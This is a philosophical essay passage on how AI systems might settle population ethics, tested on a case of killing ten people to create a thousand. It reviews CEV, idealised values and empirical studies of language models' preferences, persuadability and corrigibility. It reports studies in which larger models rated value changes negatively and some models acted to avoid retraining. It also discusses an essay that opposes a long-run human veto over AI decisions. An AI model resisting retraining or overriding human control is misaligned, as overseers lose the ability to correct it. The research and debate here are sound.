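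Johann Frick's work supports a deeper objection to the first step. He argues that our reasons to make people's lives go well are conditional on those people existing, just as we have reason to keep our promises but no reason to make extra promises so that we can keep them. On this account, welfare matters because people matter and it is good for them. So the ten have a claim to their remaining lives, but the thousand have no claim to be created. Thornley's cases with Amy and Bobby are still a problem for Frick, but an AI sincerely looking for the moral truth could decide that this problem is easier to accept than the ten deaths.

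Expert opinion wouldn't settle the matter for the AI. The PhilPapers survey did not ask about population ethics. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists argued in a joint statement, "What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?", that a theory is not inadequate just because it implies that conclusion. They did not endorse any one alternative. An AI that trusted them would give less weight to the Repugnant Conclusion as an objection to the total view, but it would still need an argument for the view.

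Following a suggestion by Armstrong, Häggström describes an agent's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals. The Moral Realism Tall Order implies that all such paths end at the same point, while the orthogonality thesis suggests that they could end almost anywhere. There might also be a moderate number of end points, and an agent's starting point would determine which one it reached. If the total view and Frick's view were both end points, an AI that began by caring about the ten might end at Frick's, even if it reasoned as well as an AI that ended at the total view.

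### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

The essay by Bentham's Bulldog, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, argues that we should eventually let AIs that aim at what is right make most high-stakes decisions. The AIs would first have to do well with less important decisions and show that they were aligned, coherent, good at philosophy and willing to revise their values. Population ethics is one of the essay's main reasons. The best world according to a critical-level view might have only about 1% of the value it could have had according to the total view, and the total view's best world might be worse than nothing according to the critical-level view. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that humans would act on the answer even if they knew it, and thinks they probably wouldn't create the world of the Repugnant Conclusion if they learned that they ought to.

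If there are no moral truths, Bentham's Bulldog would have the AIs follow a moral parliament of the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. In the essay's example, 50% of people accept the total view, 30% a person-affecting view and 20% a critical-level view. In the replacement choice, the first group votes for Replace and the second for Keep, so whether the ten live could depend on the third group's threshold. With a threshold of 30, the third group votes for Keep and the parliament splits 50 to 50. With a threshold below 19.5, the third group votes for Replace, which wins by 70 to 30.

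The essay also considers people who care about particular things and don't mind whether those things are objectively good. It compares them to someone about to drink a liquid they don't know is poisoned. They would not want the drink if they knew more, so they have a reason not to drink it now. Similarly, if your idealised self would care about the objective good, you have a reason to care about it now. But the poison example is persuasive because the drinker already wants to live. If one of the ten learned that her idealised self would accept being replaced, she might reasonably reply that this self no longer wants what she wants.

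More practically, the essay suggests that humans could keep the solar system while AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. This would probably save the ten while giving up very little. But an AI that aims only at what is right will respect the agreement only while it thinks breaking it would be wrong. The essay suggests making an early handover reversible by law. In the longer run it opposes a human veto, which it compares to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves.

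The main alternative the essay considers is to have AIs lock in something close to our current values, which it says the computer scientist David Duvenaud seems to favour. The essay objects that we would be horrified if any past society had done this. That is a strong objection to locking in all our values, but a much weaker one to locking in a single protection, such as a rule against killing people to make room for others. The extinction that Hendrycks fears in *Suicidal Compassion* is one reason to want such a rule. If the total view is true and morality always requires the best outcome, the rule would keep the ten alive by stopping an AI from doing what is right.

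## An agent that defers to idealised human values

An AI could aim at what humans would want if they knew more, thought for longer or were more consistent, rather than at moral truth. Such an AI needs an idealisation procedure, a rule for working out from people's present values what they would value under better conditions. It has no population axiology of its own to protect, so it would protect the procedure as the fixed-list AI protects its list, and choose Keep or Replace according to the result. Whether it moves to the total view therefore depends on whether people would do so under those conditions, and on how its designers set up the procedure. The designers must decide whose values to include, what information to add and in what order, when to stop, and whether possible people have a say.

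### Better-informed versions of ourselves

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) distinguishes a person's decision from their volition. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

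Ideal-advisor theories apply the same idea to a person's good, holding that what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would want for you. Dorsey describes the general approach as making your good depend on what you would desire with full information or full experience, rather than on what you desire now. A broader view, idealizing subjectivism, covers everything a person cares about. *On the limits of idealized values* defines it as the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value.

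The difference between the two matters in the replacement choice. Suppose Nora is one of the ten. An adviser who knows everything and wants only what is good for Nora will recommend Keep, which gives her 50 units instead of 0. If the AI follows one such adviser for each of the ten, it acts on the fixed-list view. But a fully informed Nora might also care about the thousand, so if the AI asks what she would value overall, the answer could be Keep or Replace.

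It is also unclear what information Nora lacks. She already knows every number in the replacement choice, so she isn't making Fred's kind of mistake. If the procedure let her live through the thousand lives from the inside, she might come to see their absence as a loss, but living through the other nine people's remaining years might make her more determined to protect them. Designers who included only one of these experiences would be pushing her towards an answer.

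The order in which someone considers cases can matter as much as the cases themselves. For example, Nora might start out evenly split between the principle that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone and the principle that welfare counts equally whoever has it. Thinking about Amy at 1 and Bobby at 100 would move her 15 percentage points towards the second principle, and thinking about the replacement choice would move her 15 points towards the first. If she discards any principle once her credence in it falls below 40%, she would keep whichever principle is favoured by the case she considers first.

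If she starts with Amy and Bobby, her credence in the person-affecting principle falls to 35% and she discards it before considering replacement. If she starts with replacement, she discards the impersonal principle. If the procedure makes her consider both cases before discarding either principle, she ends up evenly split again. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate path dependence, where the same person can receive the same information and reach different values because of the order in which she considers it.

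### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should first work out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". The AI would extrapolate our wishes in the way we would want it to, and act on those that agree with each other.

The condition about the people we wish we were allows the AI to leave out some present desires. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. Fred actually hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he became less hateful, as he hopes to, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the murder from Fred's volition. He includes the condition about growing up together because a model of each person reflecting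 alone would miss the social forces that make people nicer.

He uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now, ranging from results she would readily agree with to results she would find incomprehensible.

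For Yudkowsky, coherence depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people share them, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He also wants the AI to need more agreement to steer people into a specific future than to rule one out, and he wants a "yes" to lose weight much faster than a "no" as the extrapolation moves further from who we are now. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks the AI probably shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecake we have. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

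These rules favour the ten. Replace is a specific and drastic act, and most people would agree to it only after a long education, if at all. The ten have a strong, clear wish to live that needs no extrapolation. So the AI could still choose Keep even if it concluded that humanity would probably adopt the total view after enough reflection.

The protection may not last, because Yudkowsky lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself if our extrapolated selves would want that. If they decided the extra caution was a mistake, the AI could drop it.

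As with surveys, the thousand matter here only if existing people would care about them. But a simulated humankind that grew up together for centuries would have children. If the designers counted those children's wishes, some possible people would get a say, but only the ones the simulation happened to produce.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. He thought he had conflated a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a nice place to live. The question about the thousand remains, because a starting procedure also has to begin with somebody's wishes.

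### Choosing without knowing who you are

A third procedure withholds information from the people choosing. John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know what position they will occupy. In a version associated with the economist John Harsanyi, the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and picks the option with the highest expected welfare, so even a selfish chooser has to take everyone's interests into account.

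When the number of people is fixed, it is clear who "anyone" is. In the replacement choice there are at least three answers.

| Who the chooser might be | Expected welfare from Keep | Expected welfare from Replace |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 10 existing people | 50 | 0 |
| Any of all 1,010 possible people | 0.5 | 19.8 |
| Someone certain to exist, whichever option is chosen | 50 | 19.8 |

In the second row, never existing counts as 0, so Keep is worth 500 ÷ 1,010 and Replace is worth 20,000 ÷ 1,010. In the third row, the chooser is one of the ten people under Keep and one of 1,010 under Replace, including the ten who die and get nothing more.

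The three rows correspond to the fixed-list view, the total view and the average view. The second veil always gives the same ranking as the total view, because it divides each option's total by the same number. If we added 5,000 possible people whom neither option would create, the expected values would fall to about 0.08 and 3.3, and Replace would still rank higher.

Changing the chooser's attitude to risk doesn't alter any of these verdicts. Rawls thought people behind the veil would judge each option by its worst position. For a chooser who is one of the ten, or who is certain to exist, the worst position is 50 under Keep and 0 under Replace, so she picks Keep. For a chooser who may be any of the 1,010, the worst position is 0 under both options. But a thousand people are in that position under Keep and only ten under Replace, so if she breaks the tie by comparing those numbers, she picks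 Replace.

If the second chooser valued never existing at more than 19.5 units, she would prefer Keep, which is also the better option on a critical-level view with a threshold above 19.5. But it's hard to see why someone thinking only of her own interests would rate not existing as highly as a life well worth living.

An opponent of the total view can object that the second veil makes no sense, because nobody can be waiting to find out whether she will ever exist. A supporter can reply that the veil is only a device for being impartial and needn't describe a possible situation. I think that reply is fair, but it gives no reason to be impartial among possible people as well as actual ones, which is what the two sides disagree about. However long the choosers reflected behind the first veil, they could still compare 50 with 0, because the rule about who may be behind the veil already settles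 the matter.

### What people think before an AI extrapolates

Ideal-advisor theories and coherent extrapolated volition both start from the values people actually have. Philosophers often assume that most people are neutral about creating happy lives. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested this assumption as part of nine online experiments with 5,776 participants in the United States.

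In one experiment, 157 people imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral. They rated the effect of adding one person at +100, the best happiness imaginable, or at −100, the worst suffering. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good, the average rating was 5.06 for adding the happy person and 3.08 for the unhappy one, so the two effects were about equally strong. Even adding a person with a neutral life was rated 4.23 on average.

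Another experiment, with 369 people, varied the size of the existing population. The average rating for adding a happy person was 5.64 if the world was empty and 4.74 if it already contained 10 billion neutral people. Over 98% of participants considered the question sensible. Caviola and colleagues also report a 2019 study by the economist Dean Spears, who asked about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of his participants thought that whether the child would suffer and whether the child would be happy were both morally relevant. Only 15% thought that suffering alone was relevant.

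An average of 5.06 is compatible with a sizeable minority who think adding a happy person is neutral, but an AI that began with these answers would start with neither a fixed-list view nor the total view. Caviola and colleagues asked 461 people to compare 1,000 people at +100 with larger, less happy populations, or to make the matching comparisons for unhappy populations. They told some participants to follow their first reaction and others to think long and hard. The table gives the average answers for happy populations, on a scale from 1 (the smaller population is definitely better) to 7 (the larger population is definitely better).

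| Larger population | Told to follow intuition | Told to reflect |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

The third row is the closest to the replacement choice. Its larger population has 100 times as many people at half the welfare, while Replace has 100 times as many at 40% of the welfare. Participants leaned towards the smaller population even when told to reflect, and in their case nobody had to die to make room for the larger one. Increasing the larger population from 100,000 to a billion hardly changed the answers.

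Reflection moved people towards the total view. The effect was statistically reliable but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in answers. We can't tell from a single short prompt where much longer reflection would lead. A supporter of the total view could argue that if one paragraph of instructions moves people half a point, a thousand years of thought might move them the rest of the way. But people might also stop at a compromise between average and total welfare, or move back away from the total view when they considered the Repugnant Conclusion.

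The final experiment, with 482 participants, found a conflict that any idealisation procedure would have to resolve. Some participants compared 1,000 people at +100 with the same thousand plus another thousand at +10. They tended to prefer the smaller population, with an average response of 2.71 when following intuition and 3.39 when reflecting. Others compared 1,000 people at −100 with the same thousand plus another thousand at −90. They tended to prefer adding the second group, although its members would be in agony, because this raised average welfare.

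When asked about such additions in general terms, participants gave the opposite answers. They thought it good to add happy people even if they were less happy than average, and bad to add unhappy people even if they were less unhappy than average. In Yudkowsky's terms, their volition is muddled. An AI that made their views consistent by keeping their general answers would move them towards the total view, while one that kept their answers about particular populations would move them towards the average view, which favours Keep.

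The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the paper. Stijn Bruers had only weak confidence in the finding against neutrality, because he expects people's views to depend on which populations they can choose between. They might be more likely to treat adding happy people as neutral when this helps them avoid a repugnant conclusion, especially after reflection. David Reinstein, who summarised the evaluations, called the paper a strong start that needs follow-up.

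The wording of the question may also matter a great deal. In one of the nine experiments, participants read about mild happiness and equally intense suffering. On average, they thought about 62% of people would have to be happy for it to be better that the population existed, or roughly 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. But the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a survey in which people wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world. The two questions differ in other ways too, so the comparison is loose. Still, a designer who chose one of them to represent human values would be making a consequential choice.

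### Values that approve of themselves

An AI that extrapolates values also needs a rule for when to stop. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Armstrong points out that the stopping rule in reflective equilibrium depends on the values being tested. A person stops reflecting when she no longer wants to change her values or her rules for revising them. The test doesn't compare her final values with her original ones, so awful values can pass if they are stable. The same is true of coherent extrapolated volition.

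Mistakes along the way make a bad result more likely, because a process that reaches a stable state by mistake will stay there. Armstrong imagines someone trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. This is difficult, but it becomes much easier if she drops one of the two values, and she is then unlikely to get it back.

The same could happen to someone trying to reconcile special concern for existing people with the thought that new happy lives are good. The longer she reflected, the more chances she would have to lose one of these by mistake. If each round of reflection carried a 1% chance of losing her special concern for existing people, the chance that she had lost it would be about 63% after 100 rounds and about 95% after 300. She could instead lose the thought that new happy lives are good. Either loss would make her values simpler and more stable.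 She might also become so attached to a possible future that she overrode her objections to it, as Nora might after living through a thousand happy lives.

Armstrong's suggested remedies are to reduce errors, specify the right values in advance, keep the result close to the starting point, and learn the signs of a bad convergence. One possible sign is a loss of complexity. A commenter proposed that resolving an inconsistency should never make an agent's morality simpler, and Armstrong replied that he had suggested something similar. This rule would count against the total view, which replaces many commitments with one sum. But another commenter noted that a person who stops applying different moral rules to different races also ends up with a simpler morality. So the rule can't settle the dispute unless we first decide which distinctions should be kept, and whether the one between people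 who exist and people who don't yet is among them.

An AI may never correct some of its settings, even if it makes no errors. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, describes properties that can take several forms, where an AI with any one form would want to keep it. Final goals are his main example. An AI will probably correct a misunderstanding of general relativity as it understands the world better, but it won't correct a desire for paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks the same applies to an AI's decision theory and to its priors, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence.

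The rule about whose values count can work in the same way. Suppose the AI consults only the ten and asks them whether it should also consult models of the thousand. If they vote out of self-interest, they refuse by ten votes to none. If the AI instead starts by consulting all 1,010, a proposal to exclude the thousand loses by 1,000 votes to ten. Self-interested voters therefore keep whichever rule the AI starts with. The ten could be generous and give the thousand a say, but the AI would then count the thousand only because the ten wanted it to.

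Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agrees in a comment on Yudkowsky's page that such settings won't fix themselves, but he sees two ways to get them right. Designers can work out the correct settings and build them in, or they can build an AI that defers to human judgments, including hypothetical ones. The second kind of AI would treat its present settings as temporary and could adopt whatever humans would endorse on reflection. Christiano finds the second approach much more promising because designers already need techniques for making an AI defer to human values, and he thinks the same techniques would let it defer to human views about decision theory and prior probabilities.

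Yudkowsky worries that, under this approach, the temporary settings could cause a catastrophe before the AI replaced them. Christiano doesn't find that convincing, especially for AIs that choose each action by what people would want done instead of pursuing a long-term goal of their own. He says problems such as blackmail don't seem to come up for these AIs.

I think Christiano's approach works best when the AI defers to actual people. It could ask the ten about Replace, and they would presumably say no. If it deferred to their hypothetical judgments, it would need an idealisation procedure, and the designers would again have to choose its settings. Actual people could also correct the AI later, but only if they still exist. After Replace, the AI could ask only the thousand, who would have good reason to be glad about the choice.

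### Whether people would end up in the same place

If nearly every reasonable procedure led nearly everyone to the same values, designers wouldn't need to worry much about the settings. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines whether this is likely in a world with advanced AI. The case for convergence is that many moral disagreements rest on factual errors, or on mistakes in reasoning that people would recognise once pointed out. AI could help people find these errors, and could let each person run billions of reflections, each lasting millions of simulated years.

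Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would be enough, because people have different starting points and would choose different ways of reflecting. They don't think present agreement is good evidence of future agreement. Most people value health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so people who value them may still have different ultimate goals. People may also agree now only because they haven't reflected much, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but can be far apart after a hundred miles.

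Past moral progress isn't a reliable guide to population ethics either. Excluded groups won better treatment partly by campaigning for it, which people who never exist can't do. Moorhouse and MacAskill also observe that a total utilitarian might see the last two centuries as a great loss in one respect, because families became smaller. They estimate that the US would now have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. So even if the total view were correct, the forces behind earlier reforms might not lead people to it.

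The essay argues that if there are no moral truths independent of what people value, ethics has too many "free parameters" for reflection to lead everyone to the same answer. Two people might both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. The idealisation procedure also has free parameters, because people can differ in how they weigh intuitions against simplicity, which arguments they find persuasive, and how far they are willing to move from their starting views.

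If there are such truths, more people might come to believe them, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the correct view to strike most people as strange or even alien. People might then avoid learning it, or learn it but not act on it. They might not want to follow their idealised selves anyway.

People who reached different values could still trade. One of the essay's examples, which resembles Bostrom's compromise, gives the Milky Way to people with common-sense values and the other reachable galaxies to total utilitarians. An AI that deferred to humanity could arrange something like this without deciding who had reflected correctly. Total utilitarians could bargain to create people like the thousand while leaving the ten alone, provided there were options besides Keep and Replace.

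Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, questions whether an idealised self should have this kind of authority. Idealizing subjectivism had been roughly his best guess about the nature of value, but he came to see problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. Nora's case illustrates all three. If she wants her idealised self to choose the procedure, she first needs a procedure to determine who that self is. If hearing the arguments in a different order would lead her to different values, there may be no fact about which values are hers. And if she waits to discover what her idealised self would value, she may be avoiding a decision that only she can make.

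Carlsmith concludes that, unless some strong empirical assumptions hold, the view can't provide a privileged standard of value. People can still be wrong about how to get what they already care about, as Fred was about the boxes. They can also choose how much authority to give to a hypothetical version of themselves. But they can't forever try to approximate that version, and must create themselves, often here and now. On this account, Nora could refuse to be replaced without being mistaken about her values, even if her idealised self would accept it.

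Yudkowsky accepts a similar limit when one human helps another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to him, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too ready to interfere for someone's own good. Yudkowsky doesn't apply this rule to a powerful AI. He wouldn't call it help to give Fred a genie that warned him about a dangerous wish and then granted it when he insisted. But Fred should be overridden because he would later regret his wish. Nora won't regret staying alive unless she first becomes someone who thinks she should have been replaced, and the AI would have to decide whether to count that person's regret as hers.

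## Language models with trained moral dispositions

Designers would have to write a utility function, a learning rule or a procedure for extrapolating Nora's wishes. The large language models behind today's chatbots and software agents have no such written core. They first learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Developers then train them on examples of good answers and on ratings of the answers they produce. Each round adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that some responses become more likely and others less. If a model objects to killing ten people to make room for a thousand, the objection is a disposition that came out of this training, not the result of a line of code that assigns 500 to Keep and 0 to Replace.

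This makes it unclear how the argument for goal preservation would apply to a language model. The realistic agent judged the total-view patch by its present utility function. A language model has no such function, so whether it would protect its values or revise them after finding a contradiction depends on which responses its training has made likely.

Experiments on this can measure a model's stated views, its inferred preferences or its goals. A stated view is what a model answers when someone asks whether creating happy people makes the world better. An inferred preference is a ranking that researchers reconstruct from many choices between outcomes. A goal guides action, so a model with the goal of protecting the ten would plan and work to keep them alive. These three can differ, as they do in a man who tells a pollster he cares about the climate and picks wind farms over coal plants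 in a survey, but has never checked where his own electricity comes from.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Some developers publish a description of the dispositions they are trying to produce. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that Anthropic released it that January and uses it directly in training to create synthetic data and rank responses.

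The constitution treats values as open to development. Anthropic uses "good values" to mean ethical care combined with the practical wisdom to apply it, rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values". Anthropic mostly prefers judgment to rules, and it explains its reasons because it wants Claude to understand them and ideally agree. It also expects to revise the document, and says that parts of its current thinking may later look deeply wrong. This description fits the AI that treats its moral theory as provisional better than the AI with a fixed list.

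But the constitution limits what Claude should do with a revised view. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to put human oversight above its other ethical principles, even when Claude is confident in its reasoning. This means not undermining the people who have legitimate authority to check and correct the model, though it doesn't require blind obedience. Anthropic wants this because training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values or mistaken views that humans need to find and fix. Claude should also respect a few hard constraints, even if someone has convinced it that ethics requires otherwise.

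If an argument persuaded Claude of the total view and authorised staff then tried to train the view out, a Claude that matched the constitution would not sabotage the training, however good it thought the argument was. It would not sabotage training that installed the total view either.

It is less clear which population axiology such a model would start with. Anthropic wants Claude to care about the people it interacts with and about "humanity as a whole", but that phrase is as open as "benefit people" and could mean the ten, everyone who will ever live, or the thousand as well. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, so a reader can't infer the model's values from the text alone.

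### From choices to preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to reconstruct models' values from their choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 models many pairs of outcomes, in both orders, and asked which the model preferred. To turn the choices into utilities, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

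P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If they differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, it picks the one with the higher average about 84% of the time.

A single set of utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also more decisive and had fewer circular preferences, with a probability below 1% for the largest. This resembles Omohundro's prediction that a self-improving AI will remove its circular preferences, but none of these models detected and repaired its own. Developers trained the models separately, and the larger ones came out of training with fewer circular preferences. A model that is consistent about parrots and property rights may still be inconsistent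 about Pat, Quinn and Ray, a case philosophers designed to be difficult.

More capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train large models on much the same text, though someone who expects all good reasoners to reach the same moral view might take it as encouraging evidence.

When the choices involved numbers of lives, the results did not seem to fit the total view. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b, often very closely, where N is the number of lives and a and b are constants. On this curve, going from 10 lives to 1,000 adds only twice as much utility as going from 1 life to 10. On the total view, with equally good lives, it adds 110 times as much. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would also trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But these results are also inconsistent with a fixed-list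 view that counts everyone on its list equally, and a model's willingness to save lives is little evidence of whether it would be willing to create them.

In an experiment on goal preservation, Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes that a model had already ranked, described futures in which its preference had flipped, and measured the model's utility for those futures. A flip is more severe when the model's current utilities for the two outcomes are further apart. The "corrigibility score" is the correlation between the severity of a flip and the model's utility for the future that contains it, so a low score means that the model tends to rate futures with severe flips below futures with mild ones. The score fell as models got larger. A large model that strongly preferred Keep would probably rate a future in which it preferred Replace below one in which it had only lost a mild preference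 for parrots.

An agent would have that preference if it judged the future by its present values. But the preference is about a described future, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't indicate that present models actively resist changes to their values. In other experiments, some models have acted to avoid having their values retrained.

### Whether the preferences motivate anything

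A consistent preference for Keep would matter less if it never affected what the model did. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences affect behavior in seven models. They first reconstructed each model's ranking of outcomes concerning religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The rankings were coherent, predicting an average of 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

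They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each prompt had two versions, one with an outcome the model ranked high and one with an outcome it ranked low. A panel of other models judged the pairs of entries without knowing which version had produced each entry.

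| What differed between the two prompts | Version tested | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the sponsor would fund | High in the model's ranking | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort | Included | 76.8% |
| Description of the model's skill | "World-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause as the prize | Included | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The models clearly wrote better when a prompt urged them to, but not when an outcome they preferred was at stake. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model's preferences motivate it in other settings.

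Disbelief in the sponsor doesn't easily explain the results, because the harmful causes were just as imaginary and still made the models' work worse. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop may come from that training rather than from any wider concern about outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues found a closer link between preferences and decisions. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting takes no effort, and a model that chose Keep every time a researcher asked might still do nothing extra to protect the ten while working on another task.

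### What argument changes

Language models often change their moral answers when someone argues with them, which can look like reflective correction. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and requests with safety implications. Geng and colleagues generated the dilemmas from 39 moral principles in a book by the philosopher Michael Sandel. They recorded each model's position before and after ten rounds of debate, and separately tested which actions it chose.

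| Model | Stated view changed after debate | Actions changed after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% |

GPT-5 changed its stated views more than its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse. So a survey of either model after a debate about replacement could be a poor guide to what it would do.

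Better reasons probably did not cause most of these changes. When Geng and colleagues had one model persuade another, information changed GPT-5's stated view 72.7% of the time, and appeals to the opinions of prominent people changed it nearly as often, at 64.4%. The gap was larger for Claude Sonnet 4, whose stated view changed 27.2% of the time in response to information and 15.1% in response to appeals to prominent people.

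*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) separates the effect of reminding a model of its earlier answer from that of persuasion. GPT-4o was most likely to switch when all three opinions it received opposed its first answer. When one of the three supported that answer, the odds of switching were about 70 times lower. This looks like conformity, but three opposing opinions also make a stronger case for switching than two opposing opinions and one supporting one. GPT-4o switched less often when its first answer was extreme.

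Models also change moral verdicts for reasons unrelated to the moral question. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen (2026) analysed 129,156 judgments from four models. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial edits but flipped when the story's point of view changed. Most of the unstable cases were morally ambiguous. So a model might well change its answer about the replacement choice depending on whether one of the ten or one of the thousand describes it, without any reasoning about population ethics.

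### What repeated reflection changes

Models might do better reflecting alone than listening to a persuader. Some models can either answer immediately or write out a long chain of reasoning first. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares these modes in five model families and asks each model which ethical framework it used. At least 75% of the answers were utilitarian or deontological (based on duties and rules). Extra thinking shifted the proportions in different directions in different families. If reasoning reliably led models towards adding up welfare, the utilitarian share should have risen in all of them. However, the models labelled their own answers, and a model can call itself utilitarian without having any view about creating people.

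Discussion between models may push their moral judgments more consistently in one direction, toward utilitarianism. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compares models that judge a moral scenario alone with models that discuss it as a group and then give a private opinion, and finds that the group models are more utilitarian. This might happen because the models found better arguments, or because their views drifted together, as happens in some human committees.

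The results of longer loops of self-revision depend heavily on the starting instructions. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts, the texts that tell them how to behave. Some had complete freedom, some had to improve themselves, and some had to pursue their own happiness. No model with complete freedom explicitly pursued happiness. None of the eighteen happiness runs ended with the model describing itself as a generic assistant, compared with nine runs with complete freedom and eight aimed at improvement. In eight of the happiness runs, the final prompt no longer mentioned a user. Similarly, a model told to make its ethics as simple as possible might arrive at the total view because of the instruction, not because reflection leads there.

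Training can also make a model's moral verdicts more consistent without improving its judgment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that practised moral argument and rewarded itself for the results. Swapping the order of two options changed its verdict in 14.3% of difficult cases before training and 6.6% afterwards, and it gave more direct verdicts and less hedged advice. But it accepted a user's framing of a problem more often, 7.5% of the time instead of 5.2%. It also still tended to side with whoever was telling the story, even when the same dispute was told from the other person's side. An AI that made its population ethics consistent could likewise become firmer in its views without judging better.

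### Whether the changes last

When a model changes its mind during a conversation, the change usually depends on the text of that conversation. Geng and colleagues define a shift as the difference between a model's answers before and after text accumulates in its context. The model's weights stay the same throughout. If a user opens a new conversation and nothing carries over from the old one, the model is as likely to choose to keep its person-affecting values as it was before anyone argued with it.

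Even within a conversation, a model's new opinion may not affect its later work. In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), researchers changed a small model's opinions and then gave it a web research task. On most measures, the model behaved much as it did without the persuasion. They repeated the procedure with moral judgments, but used only two scenarios and one research task, too few to support a general conclusion.

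A moral change in a model can last if it is stored in the weights or in a memory that the model reads later. The model that trained on its own moral arguments still answered new questions more firmly, because training had altered its weights. A rewritten prompt lasts as long as the system uses it. Whether a language model keeps its values therefore depends partly on how the system is built. A model with no memory will return to its old values without trying to protect them. If the model can save its conclusions, a single odd conversation could lead it to give up those values.

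### Herd's argument about agents that examine their goals

The AI safety researcher Seth Herd argued in 2025 that a more capable agent would have reason to examine its goals without being asked. He imagines an assistant that handles long projects, remembers what it learns, and has been thoroughly trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. To work well, it has to keep checking why it is doing each task. For example, it sorts fake reviews from real ones to evaluate a product, and it evaluates the product because a user asked. It can then ask why it does what users ask, but the answer is somewhere in its weights, where neither the agent nor its developers can simply read it.

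Herd accepts the usual point that an agent won't achieve a goal, such as fetching coffee, if questioning it leads the agent to abandon it. But misunderstanding a goal also makes it harder to achieve, so an agent with an unclear goal has a reason to clarify it. Steve Petersen's AI interpreted its vague goal for a similar reason.

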